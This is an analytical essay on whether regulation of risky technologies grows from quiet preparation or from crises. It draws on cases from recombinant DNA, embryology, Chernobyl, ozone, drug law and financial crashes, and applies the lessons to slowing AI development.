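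People also forget. In 1990 Linda Argote and colleagues estimated that wartime shipyards would have kept only about 3 per cent of their accumulated know-how after a year without production, though later work found slower forgetting. A welder who repeats the same joint gets much clearer feedback than an official who drafts one rule every few years, so the learning curve probably fits hospitals and testing laboratories better than legislatures.

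### Rules made before large harm

The closest historical test of whether institutions learn steadily is whether governments have regulated a risky technology before it did much damage. Three examples come from genetics and embryology.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues had warned him that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer. In 1973 other scientists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine recombinant DNA experiments, which combine DNA from different sources, and in July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly called for a pause on the riskiest ones. About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with safety precautions matched to the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH),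 which funded most of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976.

The process took about three years. Nobody had fallen ill, and no scandal or court case forced action. From 1978 the NIH loosened the guidelines in steps as evidence suggested that the danger was lower than scientists had feared. This is a very clear case of steady learning. It was also institutionally easy, because the community was small, its members understood the risk better than anyone else, and the NIH could attach conditions to grants without asking Congress for a law.

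The British rules on embryos followed a success, the birth in England in July 1978 of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 the committee recommended a licensing body for clinics and a ban on keeping embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament put both into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, twelve years after the birth.

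A small scandal, much like a crisis, did prompt Parliament to act quickly on one of Warnock's proposals. In January 1985 newspapers reported that Kim Cotton had been paid to bear a child for another couple, and by July Parliament had banned commercial surrogacy. Parliament took another five years to act on the rest of the proposals.

The wait probably improved the outcome for supporters of embryo research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned the research, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. Researchers then set up a voluntary licensing body and spent years explaining their work to politicians, and in 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research under licence. The two votes are not strictly comparable, because fewer members voted in 1985 and an election came in between. Still, five years of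 argument probably explain some of the reversal.

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them. Congress was responding to the Human Genome Project and to the worry that people would refuse useful tests for fear of losing their insurance or jobs. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced the first bill in 1995, thirteen years before the law passed.

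Two court cases helped supporters of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act. In 1998 a federal appeals court ruled for employees of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, who said it had tested them for sickle cell trait without their consent, and Congress cited the case in the Act. In 2001 a federal agency sued a railway that had secretly run genetic tests on workers with wrist injuries. Neither case seems to have determined when the law passed. The Senate passed versions of the bill unanimously in 2003 and 2005, but the House leadership didn't bring them to a vote. The House passed it in 2007, after an election changed control of the chamber. That election did more than either case to reduce the friction that had delayed the law.

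So regulation does not require large harm first. Only the surrogacy ban clearly came when it did because of a scandal. However, all of these cases ended in rules, so they can't be used to estimate how many technologies went unregulated because nothing went wrong. The rules were also slow to arrive. If legislation on AI took twelve or thirteen years, as it did for embryology and genetic discrimination, one extra year would mainly help a process already under way.

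### Carlsmith's case for time at each stage

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject for himself, argues that at each stage of AI development, people need enough time to make sure the systems they build next won't escape human control, and that they fail if they don't have it. This fits the steady-learning view because researchers can learn from experiments on existing models, without an incident.

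Carlsmith wants restraint to apply again at each new level of capability, rather than a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He wants safety standards that developers must meet before moving on, and a realistic way of meeting them. He would also let alignment research on real AI systems continue throughout, including research done by AI. On the experience curve, x would then keep growing while development waits, which would not happen in a complete shutdown.

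Carlsmith also estimates how much a year's delay must reduce AI risk to be worthwhile. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

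On an 80 per cent curve, the early years matter most. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 20 per cent after one year of serious safety work and falls to 80 per cent of its level each time the years of work double. The second year cuts it by 4 percentage points, the fifth by 0.9 and the sixth by 0.7. Delay stops being worthwhile after the fifth year if the only harm we count from waiting is ordinary deaths among people now alive, and after about the twenty-third if we count only the risk to civilisation as a whole.

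Outsiders could also shorten the useful period. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. Progress would probably slow during a pause, but he still doubts that restraint could last for decades.

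His case is strongest for safety research and much weaker for the rest of society. He mentions wider preparation for advanced AI as another use of the time, but he doesn't try to show that governments or hospitals would use the time well. He also worries that a long pause could build up an *overhang*, a stock of unreleased progress that harms a society unprepared for it.

Researchers and legislatures may also need the time at different points. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the objection that safety work is probably best done just before developers build the dangerous systems, so an early delay gains little. Restraint at each new capability level largely answers this objection for researchers. But if a law takes a decade to pass, a delay of a year or two just before the dangerous systems arrive will help legislatures only if someone started drafting the law long before.

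## The view that quiet time prepares what a crisis then puts to use

The third group of scholars, who stress preparation, think calm years largely decide what a reform will contain, while a crisis produces the votes to pass it. Time and crisis therefore complement each other. Roughly, the chance of a well-designed reform in a given year is the chance that a policy window opens multiplied by the chance that a usable proposal is ready when it does. If those chances are 10 and 20 per cent, the chance of reform is 2 per cent. Quiet work that raises readiness to 60 per cent triples the chance of reform to 6 per cent, but it achieves nothing if no window can open.

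### Three streams and a window

The view comes mainly from Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington and concluded that problems, solutions and politics move in three largely separate streams.

In the problem stream, officials decide which conditions deserve action, perhaps because a statistic has suddenly worsened, a programme has failed or a disaster has struck. In the policy stream, civil servants, academics and lobbyists work on proposals. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe how these specialists try out ideas on one another for years, over lunch, at hearings and in draft bills. A proposal survives if it looks workable, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost and could win support from the public and elected politicians. The politics stream consists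 of elections, pressure from interest groups and politicians' sense of the national mood.

Most policy windows close unused because attention shifts before anyone can design a solution from scratch. The advocates Kingdon called *policy entrepreneurs* therefore keep proposals ready and look for a problem to attach them to, sometimes one quite different from the one they first had in mind. Cairney and Zahariadis add that politicians may keep paying attention to a problem only if they know a solution already exists.

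A window doesn't have to involve harm. Elections and annual budgets open windows on known dates, even in quiet years. A disaster doesn't always open one. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reports Birkland's finding that whether it does depends partly on how clear the causes are and whether organised groups are ready to campaign. Later scholars also distinguish the window that puts an issue on the agenda from a second one, in which politicians have to assemble a majority for a particular measure, so an issue can reach the agenda without a measure being adopted.

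### Chernobyl and the ozone layer

The conventions that followed Chernobyl are probably the clearest example of institutions being prepared for a crisis. Governments founded the UN-linked International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, with the Soviet Union among its first members. After Three Mile Island, the agency reviewed its safety standards and offered inspections to countries that asked. No treaty followed, since the harm had stayed inside the US, but the agency published voluntary guidelines on how countries could help one another after a nuclear accident (1984) and which accidents they should report to their neighbours (1985).

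The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and fallout spread across Europe. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international early-warning system and a conference under the IAEA. Government experts met in Vienna in July and had drafted two conventions by mid-August. The agency opened both for signature on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One requires a country to promptly warn others of an accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries ask for and provide help.

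Diplomats probably could not have done this as quickly without the agency. The Soviet Union might have stayed away from a conference that Western governments called, and those governments might not have trusted a Soviet one. The IAEA also had both nuclear engineers and lawyers who could draft a treaty. Diplomats did produce the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 in 14 months outside an established forum, but the US, Russia and China all stayed out of it.

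However, a ready text was not enough. The IAEA had written detailed safety codes for reactors before 1986, yet governments didn't adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and even then they accepted general duties rather than the codes. The shock and the agency were the same for both subjects, but agreeing to warn neighbours was a much smaller commitment for governments than letting others set rules for their power stations.

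The ozone treaty took longer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began coordinating research in 1977 and convened treaty talks in 1982, while manufacturers resisted limits. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs. They agreed to keep negotiating over cuts.

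Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone above Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. In 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, came out in favour of international limits, and the Reagan administration, usually hostile to regulation, pushed for a strong treaty. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Governments later tightened the limits, as the treaty allowed. Countries have since phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

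Much of this case can be read as evidence of steady learning. Governments had written the framework treaty and planned the next talks before they knew about the ozone hole, and scientists didn't confirm that CFCs caused it until after the Montreal conference. The hole probably made politicians more willing to accept cuts, but nobody can say how much weaker the Protocol would have been without it. Preparation was incomplete, because DuPont had scaled back its search for CFC substitutes around 1980 and in 1986 still thought they were about five years away.

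### Two shocks with weak international results

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale, as Chernobyl had, and the IAEA had more members and more treaties than in 1986. Yet by September its members had agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 convention to set stricter requirements for new and existing reactors, but in 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

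Much of the fallout blew over the Pacific, so few foreign governments faced a frightened public. The Chernobyl conventions had also filled the most obvious gap. A crisis may therefore produce modest results partly because earlier reforms succeeded, which we miss if we only count treaties.

COVID-19 is a harder case for the preparation view, because governments had prepared. They began revising the International Health Regulations in 1995 and finished in 2005, after the SARS outbreak made the work more urgent. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore had binding rules on reporting outbreaks and a procedure for declaring an emergency. It declared one in January 2020, but governments then mostly acted independently.

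In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) ask how a crisis could lead to global coordination on AI. They treat the global response to COVID-19 as a failure to avoid repeating, and blame it on disputes about the origin of the virus, the politicisation of expertise, competition for vaccines and the WHO's lack of enforcement powers.

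WHO members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021, as the Omicron variant was spreading. They adopted one in May 2025, without the US, and left the terms for sharing pathogens for later. The first of the two windows opened during the emergency, but attention had faded by the time negotiators had a text for the second.

### Two lists of conditions

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, compare COVID-19 with the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which governments greatly expanded bank regulation, and with WannaCry, a 2017 software attack that infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. They conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls equally on all major powers, experts in the field already have authority, and bodies that can coordinate a response already exist.

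Other AI governance researchers have drawn up a similar list from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone treaty and recent epidemics. They look for a trusted expert body, clear evidence of the cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests and a ready solution. The last is missing from Chatham House's four conditions, although it recommends negotiating frameworks in advance. Here is how the five conditions apply to the four cases:

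| Condition | Chernobyl | Ozone | Fukushima | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted expert body | Yes: IAEA | Yes: UNEP | Yes: IAEA | Partly: WHO |
| Clear cause | The source, yes; the reactor's design flaws, only partly | Not until after the treaty | Yes | No: disputed origin |
| Harm across borders | Yes, mainly in Europe | Expected everywhere | Little | Yes, everywhere |
| Aligned political interests | Yes | Yes, by 1987 | No | No |
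| Ready solution | Yes, for warning and help | Mostly | No agreed one | No agreed one |

The scale of the harm doesn't explain the results, since COVID-19 did by far the most harm. Nor does the existence of an expert body, since all four cases had one. Chatham House says that COVID-19 lacked "institutional foundations", but the IAEA couldn't enforce reactor safety in 1986 either, and we might have rated the WHO more highly if the pandemic had gone better. Countries also adopted the Chernobyl conventions without all major powers suffering equal harm, since the accident barely affected the US.

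Only aligned politics and a ready solution separate the two successes from the two failures, and both are much easier to judge afterwards. We often infer that governments were willing to sign from the fact that they signed, so this condition nearly restates the result. Five yes-or-no conditions also allow 32 combinations, and we can't tell from four cases which conditions matter.

### Drafts that never met a window

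Both lists rest on famous cases, and a crisis often becomes a famous policy case because reform followed it. Suppose, for illustration, that advocates had a draft ready for 40 of 50 crises, and that reform followed 8 of those 40 and 2 of the other 10. A fifth of crises led to reform with or without a draft, so the drafts made no difference to whether reform happened. But 80 per cent of the reforms began with a draft, which would look like strong support for preparation if we didn't also count the crises that led to no reform.

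Researchers using Kingdon's framework rarely do that kind of counting. In *Alive and Kicking at 40*, Zohlnhöfer and Herweg cite reviews that found 645 articles applying the framework between 2000 and 2022, and note that the vast majority of applications are case studies. They defend the framework but warn colleagues against storytelling and confirmation bias. Cairney and Zahariadis discuss a related complaint, that scholars tend to identify a window only after they have a reform to explain.

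The convention to regulate Antarctic mining is an example of a draft that failed. Governments negotiated it for six years and adopted the text in 1988. In early 1989 a supply ship spilled fuel off the Antarctic coast, and the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil in Alaska. Australia and France then turned against the convention, which never took effect, and in 1991 governments agreed to ban mining instead. The ban had also been prepared before the spills, but by environmental groups, which had campaigned for years to make Antarctica a world park.

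It is also hard to tell in advance who is prepared. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the US first and the UK second for pandemic preparedness, and both then suffered high death rates. Researchers who later adjusted for age and uncounted deaths found that higher scores were associated with lower mortality, though the US remained an exception. The index measured national capacity rather than the prospects for a treaty, so this is only an indirect test.

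A better test would start before any crisis, with researchers recording which proposals specialists consider workable and affordable and which politicians would sponsor them. The researchers could then check whether crises with a ready proposal led to reform more often than other crises, and whether those reforms worked better.

### What a quiet year could prepare for AI

Chatham House suggests investing in AI safety institutes (public bodies that evaluate advanced models), networks for exchanging technical information and frameworks that governments can activate quickly. It observes that crises often produce governance of some kind, and that the quality of that governance depends heavily on the work done beforehand. On this argument, preparation can be useful even if it doesn't make reform more likely. In the invented example above, the drafts could have been worth writing if the 8 reforms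 that used them were better than the 2 that didn't.

AI lacks some of the conditions that helped in 1986. No international body combines the IAEA's technical standing with a membership that includes the main rivals, and it may be difficult to tell whether a developer, a customer or the model itself caused a failure. A policy window may also open for a different subject from the one specialists have prepared for. Signé cites Schiff's 2024 finding that public attention on social media influenced Congress's attention to the economic effects of AI but not to its ethics. Specialists with draft safety proposals may therefore have to attach them to a dispute about jobs.

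Drafts about AI also go out of date. Suppose a technical rule stays usable for 18 months at the present pace of AI development, and each year has a 20 per cent chance of bringing a crisis that opens a window. The chance that a window opens while the rule is still usable is then about 28 per cent. If developers halve the pace and the rule lasts three years, the chance rises to about 49 per cent. If slower development also halves the yearly chance of a crisis, it falls back to about 27 per cent. Fewer crises would be welcome, but less of the drafting would then be used in this way.

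A forum that rival governments already belong to should stay useful much longer than a technical rule. The Soviet Union joined the IAEA in 1957, and its membership was still useful when the Chernobyl reactor exploded 29 years later, although reactors had changed a great deal in that time.

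## Whether disasters cause reform, and how good and lasting the reform is

The argument that slowing AI without a crisis would produce little adaptation depends on the claim that visible harm sets off reform. People who stress preparation accept much of that claim, since they expect a crisis to create the votes for reform. A list of disasters that led to laws isn't enough to test the claim. We also need to know how often disasters led to no reform, and how often governments acted without a disaster.

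### What officials learned from different hazards

Birkland has probably done more than anyone to compare hazards. According to Reiners (2007), in *Review of Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined whether disasters put an issue on the policy agenda, and his *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) examined whether policymakers then learned from them. By learning, Birkland means that policymakers take in something new.

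The first book tracked congressional hearings and press coverage after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The effect of this attention depended on who was organised to use it. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for research and stronger buildings, but no comparable group lobbied after hurricanes. Oil spills helped environmental groups because the harm was easy to photograph and to blame on someone. After Three Mile Island, opponents of nuclear power pointed to the melted core and supporters replied that the containment had held, so the accident changed few minds among people who had already taken sides.

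For the second book, Birkland counted stories in the *New York Times* from January 1990 to October 2002:

| | Hurricanes | Earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| All stories | 376 | 345 |
| Stories about a particular event | 363 | 135 |
| Other stories | 13 | 210 |
| Share of event stories that discussed the science | 4 per cent | 19 per cent |

Journalists wrote about hurricanes when one was coming or had just struck, but they wrote about earthquakes in quiet months too, for example when discussing where to put nuclear power plants. Specialists can therefore keep a danger in the news without a disaster, though coverage is evidence only of attention, not of reform.

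In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland looked at whether people acted differently after disasters by studying mitigation, meaning work that reduces the damage from future disasters, such as stricter building codes. Congress did pass mitigation laws after disasters. It funded earthquake research in 1977 with the Alaska and San Fernando earthquakes in mind, and after the Midwest floods of 1993 it made it easier for homeowners on floodplains to sell their homes and move away.

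From 1988 to mid-1996, the main federal programme for disaster mitigation spent less than 2 per cent as much as general disaster relief. States could get the mitigation money only after a disaster, although specialists agreed that the work should be done beforehand. In 2000 Congress created a fund for mitigation before disasters, because the earlier law had disappointed people and not because of any one catastrophe. Even so, Birkland concluded in 2006 that officials were behaving much as before, since politicians gain more from quick, generous relief than from mitigation. The Clinton administration had learned from the federal government's poor response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 that fast relief brings political benefits.

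Aviation security followed a similar course until 2001. A bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, and Congress passed a security law two years later. When TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, a presidential commission recommended tighter screening, although investigators eventually blamed the explosion on vapour in a fuel tank. Airlines and regulators had not carried out many of these measures by 11 September 2001. Congress put airport screening under a new federal agency within ten weeks of that day's attacks.

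Birkland's conditions for learning are media attention, an issue that matters to much of the public, advocacy groups, and existing policy ideas. A disaster can supply the first two, but the groups and ideas generally have to exist beforehand, as the preparation view would predict.

### The drug law of 1938

The US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is a standard example of reform prompted by disaster. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 adults and 34 children died in the autumn of 1937 after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine. The manufacturer had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and had not tested the mixture for safety because no law required it to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that they contained alcohol. President Roosevelt signed the Act the following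 June, and the FDA's *How did the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act come about?* describes the deaths as the tipping point.

Carpenter and Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), discuss this kind of story as the "tragedy narrative" of regulation, in which a dramatic event stirs the public to push politicians to act. The congressional hearings they list as sources ran from December 1933 to August 1935, ending two years before anyone took the elixir. According to the FDA's *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, the agency was already seeking quality standards for food, a ban on false claims for medicines, clearer rights to inspect factories, and powers over cosmetics and medical devices.

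The Senate had passed versions of the bill in 1935 and the spring of 1937, and the House had passed one in 1936, but the two chambers could not agree on whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police advertising. The deaths led Congress to add a requirement that the Senate's 1937 version lacked. Under the final Act, a manufacturer had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell it only if the agency did not object, normally within 60 days.

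It is less clear whether the deaths also saved the rest of the bill. Mothers of the victims wrote to Roosevelt, and women's organisations campaigned for a strong law. But in March 1938 Congress also removed the main cause of the deadlock by giving control of advertising to the Trade Commission. A weaker Act would probably have passed within a few years anyway, though the evidence for this is thin. The clause added in response to the deaths mattered most in the long run. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later book on the agency, calls the ability to keep new drugs off the market the agency's most important regulatory power.

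By 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver had spent over two years investigating the drug industry, and his weakened bill was close to failure. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects abroad. For the US this was largely a near miss, because the FDA had not approved the drug. The scandal won the votes for a stronger law, which Congress passed within months. Much of its content came from Kefauver's earlier draft. Its main innovation was to require manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked, which Kefauver had already proposed and which had little to do with thalidomide's dangers.

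### Crashes and new financial rules

*What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, Banner's review of share trading rules in England and the US, traces the link between harm and regulation back three centuries. Every such rule that Parliament passed or even considered in the eighteenth century came immediately after a sustained fall in prices. New York passed the first significant American rules after the crash of 1792, and Congress passed the federal securities acts soon after the crash of 1929. New technologies such as the telegraph and the telephone brought no similar burst of rules.

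Banner says this is a trend, not a law of nature. He lists six periods of falling prices in eighteenth-century England. Parliament considered new rules in five of them but seems to have done nothing about the fall of 1758–62.

Unlike Birkland's explanation, his doesn't require anyone to learn anything. He argues that many people always distrust speculators, but restrictions can't pass while prices are rising because too many others are making money. A crash removes that opposition. If AI regulation works the same way, a collapse in the value of AI companies could open a policy window even if no AI system had hurt anyone.

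### Counting what didn't happen

Disasters that change little easily drop out of the record. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 675,000 Americans but led to little lasting federal reform, and for decades few people outside medicine discussed it. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists twelve kinds of event from the history of technology and gives a policy or political result for ten of them. That share is reasonable for a list of influential events, but it can't be used to estimate how often events of these kinds have influence.

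A fair test would start by defining harm and reform without reference to each other. It would then count four things, which are periods with harm and reform, harm and no reform, reform and no harm, and neither. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, comes close to this for American banking. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, took the dates of crises from economists and a list of important banking laws from a federal agency. She counted a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a crisis or within two years of its end. Her dates and regression estimates for 1927–2010 correspond to these counts:

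| | Years with an important banking law | Years without one |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis years, plus two years after | 10 | 11 |
| Other years | 12 | 51 |

Congress passed an important law in 48 per cent of crisis years and 19 per cent of other years. That is good evidence that crises and laws are linked, but also that crises aren't necessary, since 15 of the 25 laws came in calm periods. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) likewise argues that many kinds of event prompt major financial laws, and that the coalitions behind them rarely last.

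Romano also stresses that all three crises in her period led to laws. That alone is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at the calm-year rate there was nearly a 40 per cent chance that all three crisis periods would contain an important law anyway. Her 21 crisis years also come from only three crises, and six of the ten laws date from one of them, the long savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. A law's date also can't show that a crisis caused it.

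A broader test, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), found no link between disasters and reform. It covered 85 countries that had reported their progress on reducing disaster risk under a UN framework, each scoring itself from 1 to 5 on 22 activities. The paper compared the change in scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with how frequent and severe disasters had been in the first period, relative to each country's own history. Countries with more or worse disasters than usual did not improve more, and if anything improved slightly less. Income, type of hazard and starting score didn't explain the result.

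About 74 per cent of the countries improved anyway. Swaziland improved most, by 1.55 points, after a period when disasters affected fewer people than usual. Chile and Japan both suffered losses far above their long-run averages. Chile gained 0.85 points, but Japan, which had been through the 2011 tsunami, reported no change.

Disasters may still matter, because the study could have missed their effects. Governments scored their own progress. The study also averaged scores across 22 activities, which can hide a large reform, because a one-point gain on one activity raises the average by only about 0.05. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 and still reported no change. The study measured whether a few years were worse than usual, which may reflect more ordinary floods rather than a rare, sudden shock. And governments adopted the UN framework in January 2005, weeks after the Indian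 Ocean tsunami, at a conference they had already planned. If the tsunami encouraged every country to do more, a comparison between countries could not detect that effect.

Still, the two tests are fairly consistent with each other. A national banking crisis makes a major law more likely, but a run of bad floods or storms doesn't reliably improve how a country prepares. Neither result supports the strong form of the burst argument, in which reform happens only after harm.

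### Whether crisis laws are worse

Scholars who think crises drive financial laws disagree about whether this is good. Some blame crises for badly designed laws, and others think constructive reform needs a crisis to start (Ohlrogge 2022, *Financial Crises and Legislation*).

Romano, the leading critic, argues that legislators who want to be re-elected have to be seen to act after a crisis, before anyone understands what went wrong. They therefore adopt whatever proposals are available, whether or not these fit the problem. Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act required the committees that oversee company audits to consist of independent directors. In *Quack Corporate Governance*, Romano (2005) pointed out that none of the four existing studies had found that independent audit committees improved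 a company's performance. This is only a partial test, because Congress wanted honest accounts more than higher profits.

Her 2024 study found that laws passed during crises contain more regulation than laws passed in calm times and are followed by more regulation, although one of the three crises had much less effect than the others. She notes that more regulation is not necessarily a mistake, since a banking crisis can damage an economy for years.

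Evidence on whether such rules work is scarcer. A paper for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) traces corporate scandals and regulation in 26 countries over more than 200 years. In a summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the researchers report that rules tend to follow scandals, but they found no evidence that the rules curb later misconduct. New rules predicted more fraud, which the researchers attribute partly to firms moving their activities to unregulated areas. Stricter rules may also turn more conduct into a recognised scandal, so part of the increase may reflect better detection.

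Harm can also set off reform of the wrong thing. AI Impacts describes how opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, after the mad cow disease scandal and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Neither event involved modified crops, but both helped bring about a moratorium on them. An AI incident could similarly lead to strict rules on whichever product was in the news.

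John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, accepts in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that crisis laws often have flaws, but argues that the alternative is usually no reform. Investors are numerous and poorly organised, while financial firms are few, wealthy and well organised, so the firms normally get their way. A crisis briefly makes it worthwhile for ambitious politicians to organise everyone else. He adds that deregulatory laws have flaws too.

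A law passed in calm times supports his last point. In December 2000, during a period of prosperity, Congress attached to a large spending bill a measure that kept most privately traded derivatives out of regulators' reach. The official inquiry into the 2007–08 crisis later called the measure a key turning point leading to the crisis. Laws can be hasty and poorly informed outside crises too. The 1938 drug law passed after a disaster, but Congress had been working on most of its provisions for years when the deaths occurred. Romano's criticism seems strongest when legislators have to design a remedy from scratch, and there is little evidence that crisis laws are generally worse than others.

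### How reforms wear down

Romano and Coffee disagree about what happens after a law passes. Romano describes a ratchet. The veto points that make a law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal, and Congress has little time to revisit matters it considers settled. Firms that have paid to comply may even come to like the rules. She quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, who said regulation was "a bit of a moat" around the bank's business.

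Coffee describes a cycle he calls the Regulatory Sine Curve. Congress passes a reform, regulators implement it with growing hesitation, enforcement weakens, and finally legislators cut the law back. In 2012 he already cited looser rules on executive pay under the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking reform after the 2007–08 crisis. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023.

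Romano and Coffee can both be right, because they describe different parts of a reform. Most of Dodd-Frank is still law, as Romano would expect, and the parts that depend on continuing effort have weakened, as Coffee would expect. Researchers writing for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2018) found that enforcement of Canadian securities law rose after the financial crisis and fell in later years. Fewer cases might also mean less misconduct, so the figures suggest but don't prove that enforcement effort weakened.

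Programmes not established by statute are especially easy to end. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for disasters. The Bush administration proposed ending it in a budget published in February 2001, on the same day an earthquake struck near Seattle, a participating city. Seattle suffered relatively little damage, and supporters gave the programme some of the credit. An attempt in Congress to restore $25 million failed. Birkland thinks the programme was vulnerable partly because it was the agency director's initiative, with no mandate from Congress, and partly because it was too new to have firm evidence of success.

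According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013), Romano's remedy for poor crisis laws is to give them expiry dates and a formal review, so that Congress has to reconsider them once it knows more. For AI, legislators could then use a quiet year to correct a rule they had written in a hurry after an incident. But if Coffee is right about who dominates in quiet years, an expiry date also gives the best-organised companies a scheduled chance to block the rule's renewal. A compulsory review without automatic expiry would avoid that, though a bad rule would stay in force whenever Congress failed to agree on a better one.

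## Whether organisations learn more from accidents than from near misses and routine work

Much adaptation happens inside organisations rather than legislatures. If organisations become safer mainly by learning from their own accidents, they will learn little in a year without one, but they could learn a lot if they also learn from near misses and ordinary work.

The statistical studies mostly suggest that organisations learn more from accidents than from near misses and routine work. They find that organisations learn from failure, and more from serious failures than from minor ones. But they also find that the lessons fade, in some industries within five years.

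### Rockets, mines, airlines and drugs

Rocket launches are useful for comparing learning from failure and success because their results are usually clear and impossible to hide. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) compared how launch organisations' past failures and successes affected their later performance. Organisations learned more from failures, and that learning faded more slowly. The size of a failure also affected how much they learned. According to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success, though they accepted that it might occur in other settings.

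This fits poorly with the experience curve, which counts every unit produced equally. But it doesn't mean that learning needs a disaster, because most launch failures destroy a satellite and kill nobody, and engineers expect some when a rocket is new. Failures are also more informative than successes. If a faulty valve destroys one rocket in twenty, a failed launch can lead engineers straight to the valve, but a successful launch is what they would usually see with or without the fault.

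Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, compared fatal and minor accidents in American coal mines. His data covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal incidents between 1983 and 2006. His university published the main results in BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster*:

| Earlier event | Fall in the risk of a fatal accident | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | About 85 per cent | Two years, then faded and was gone after about five |
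| Minor accident at the same mine | 7 per cent | One year |
| Fatal accident at another American mine | 2.5 to 3 per cent | Grew stronger after three or four years, then tapered off |

If the effects of minor accidents simply compound, a mine would need about 26 of them in a year to match the effect of one fatal accident.

The 85 per cent figure probably rests on very few accidents. Madsen says that a typical mine has a fatal accident once every 250 years. At that rate, we would expect seven or eight repeat accidents in the two years after all 938 incidents, so a fall of 85 per cent means that about one happened. (If most of the incidents were at unusually dangerous mines, we would expect more repeats, and the estimate would be firmer.)

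The small effect on other mines could prevent more fatal incidents than the large effect at a single mine, because it applies to thousands of mines. American mines had about 39 fatal incidents a year, so a 2.5 per cent fall across them would prevent about one a year, while an 85 per cent fall at one average mine would prevent about one every 300 years. But the effect on other mines can't simply accumulate with each incident. If it did, a year's incidents would cut the risk everywhere by more than 60 per cent, which is hard to believe.

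Madsen could not tell from his data why mines forget, but he suspects staff turnover, which was 37 per cent a year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of the original workforce would remain after five years, roughly when the effect disappeared.

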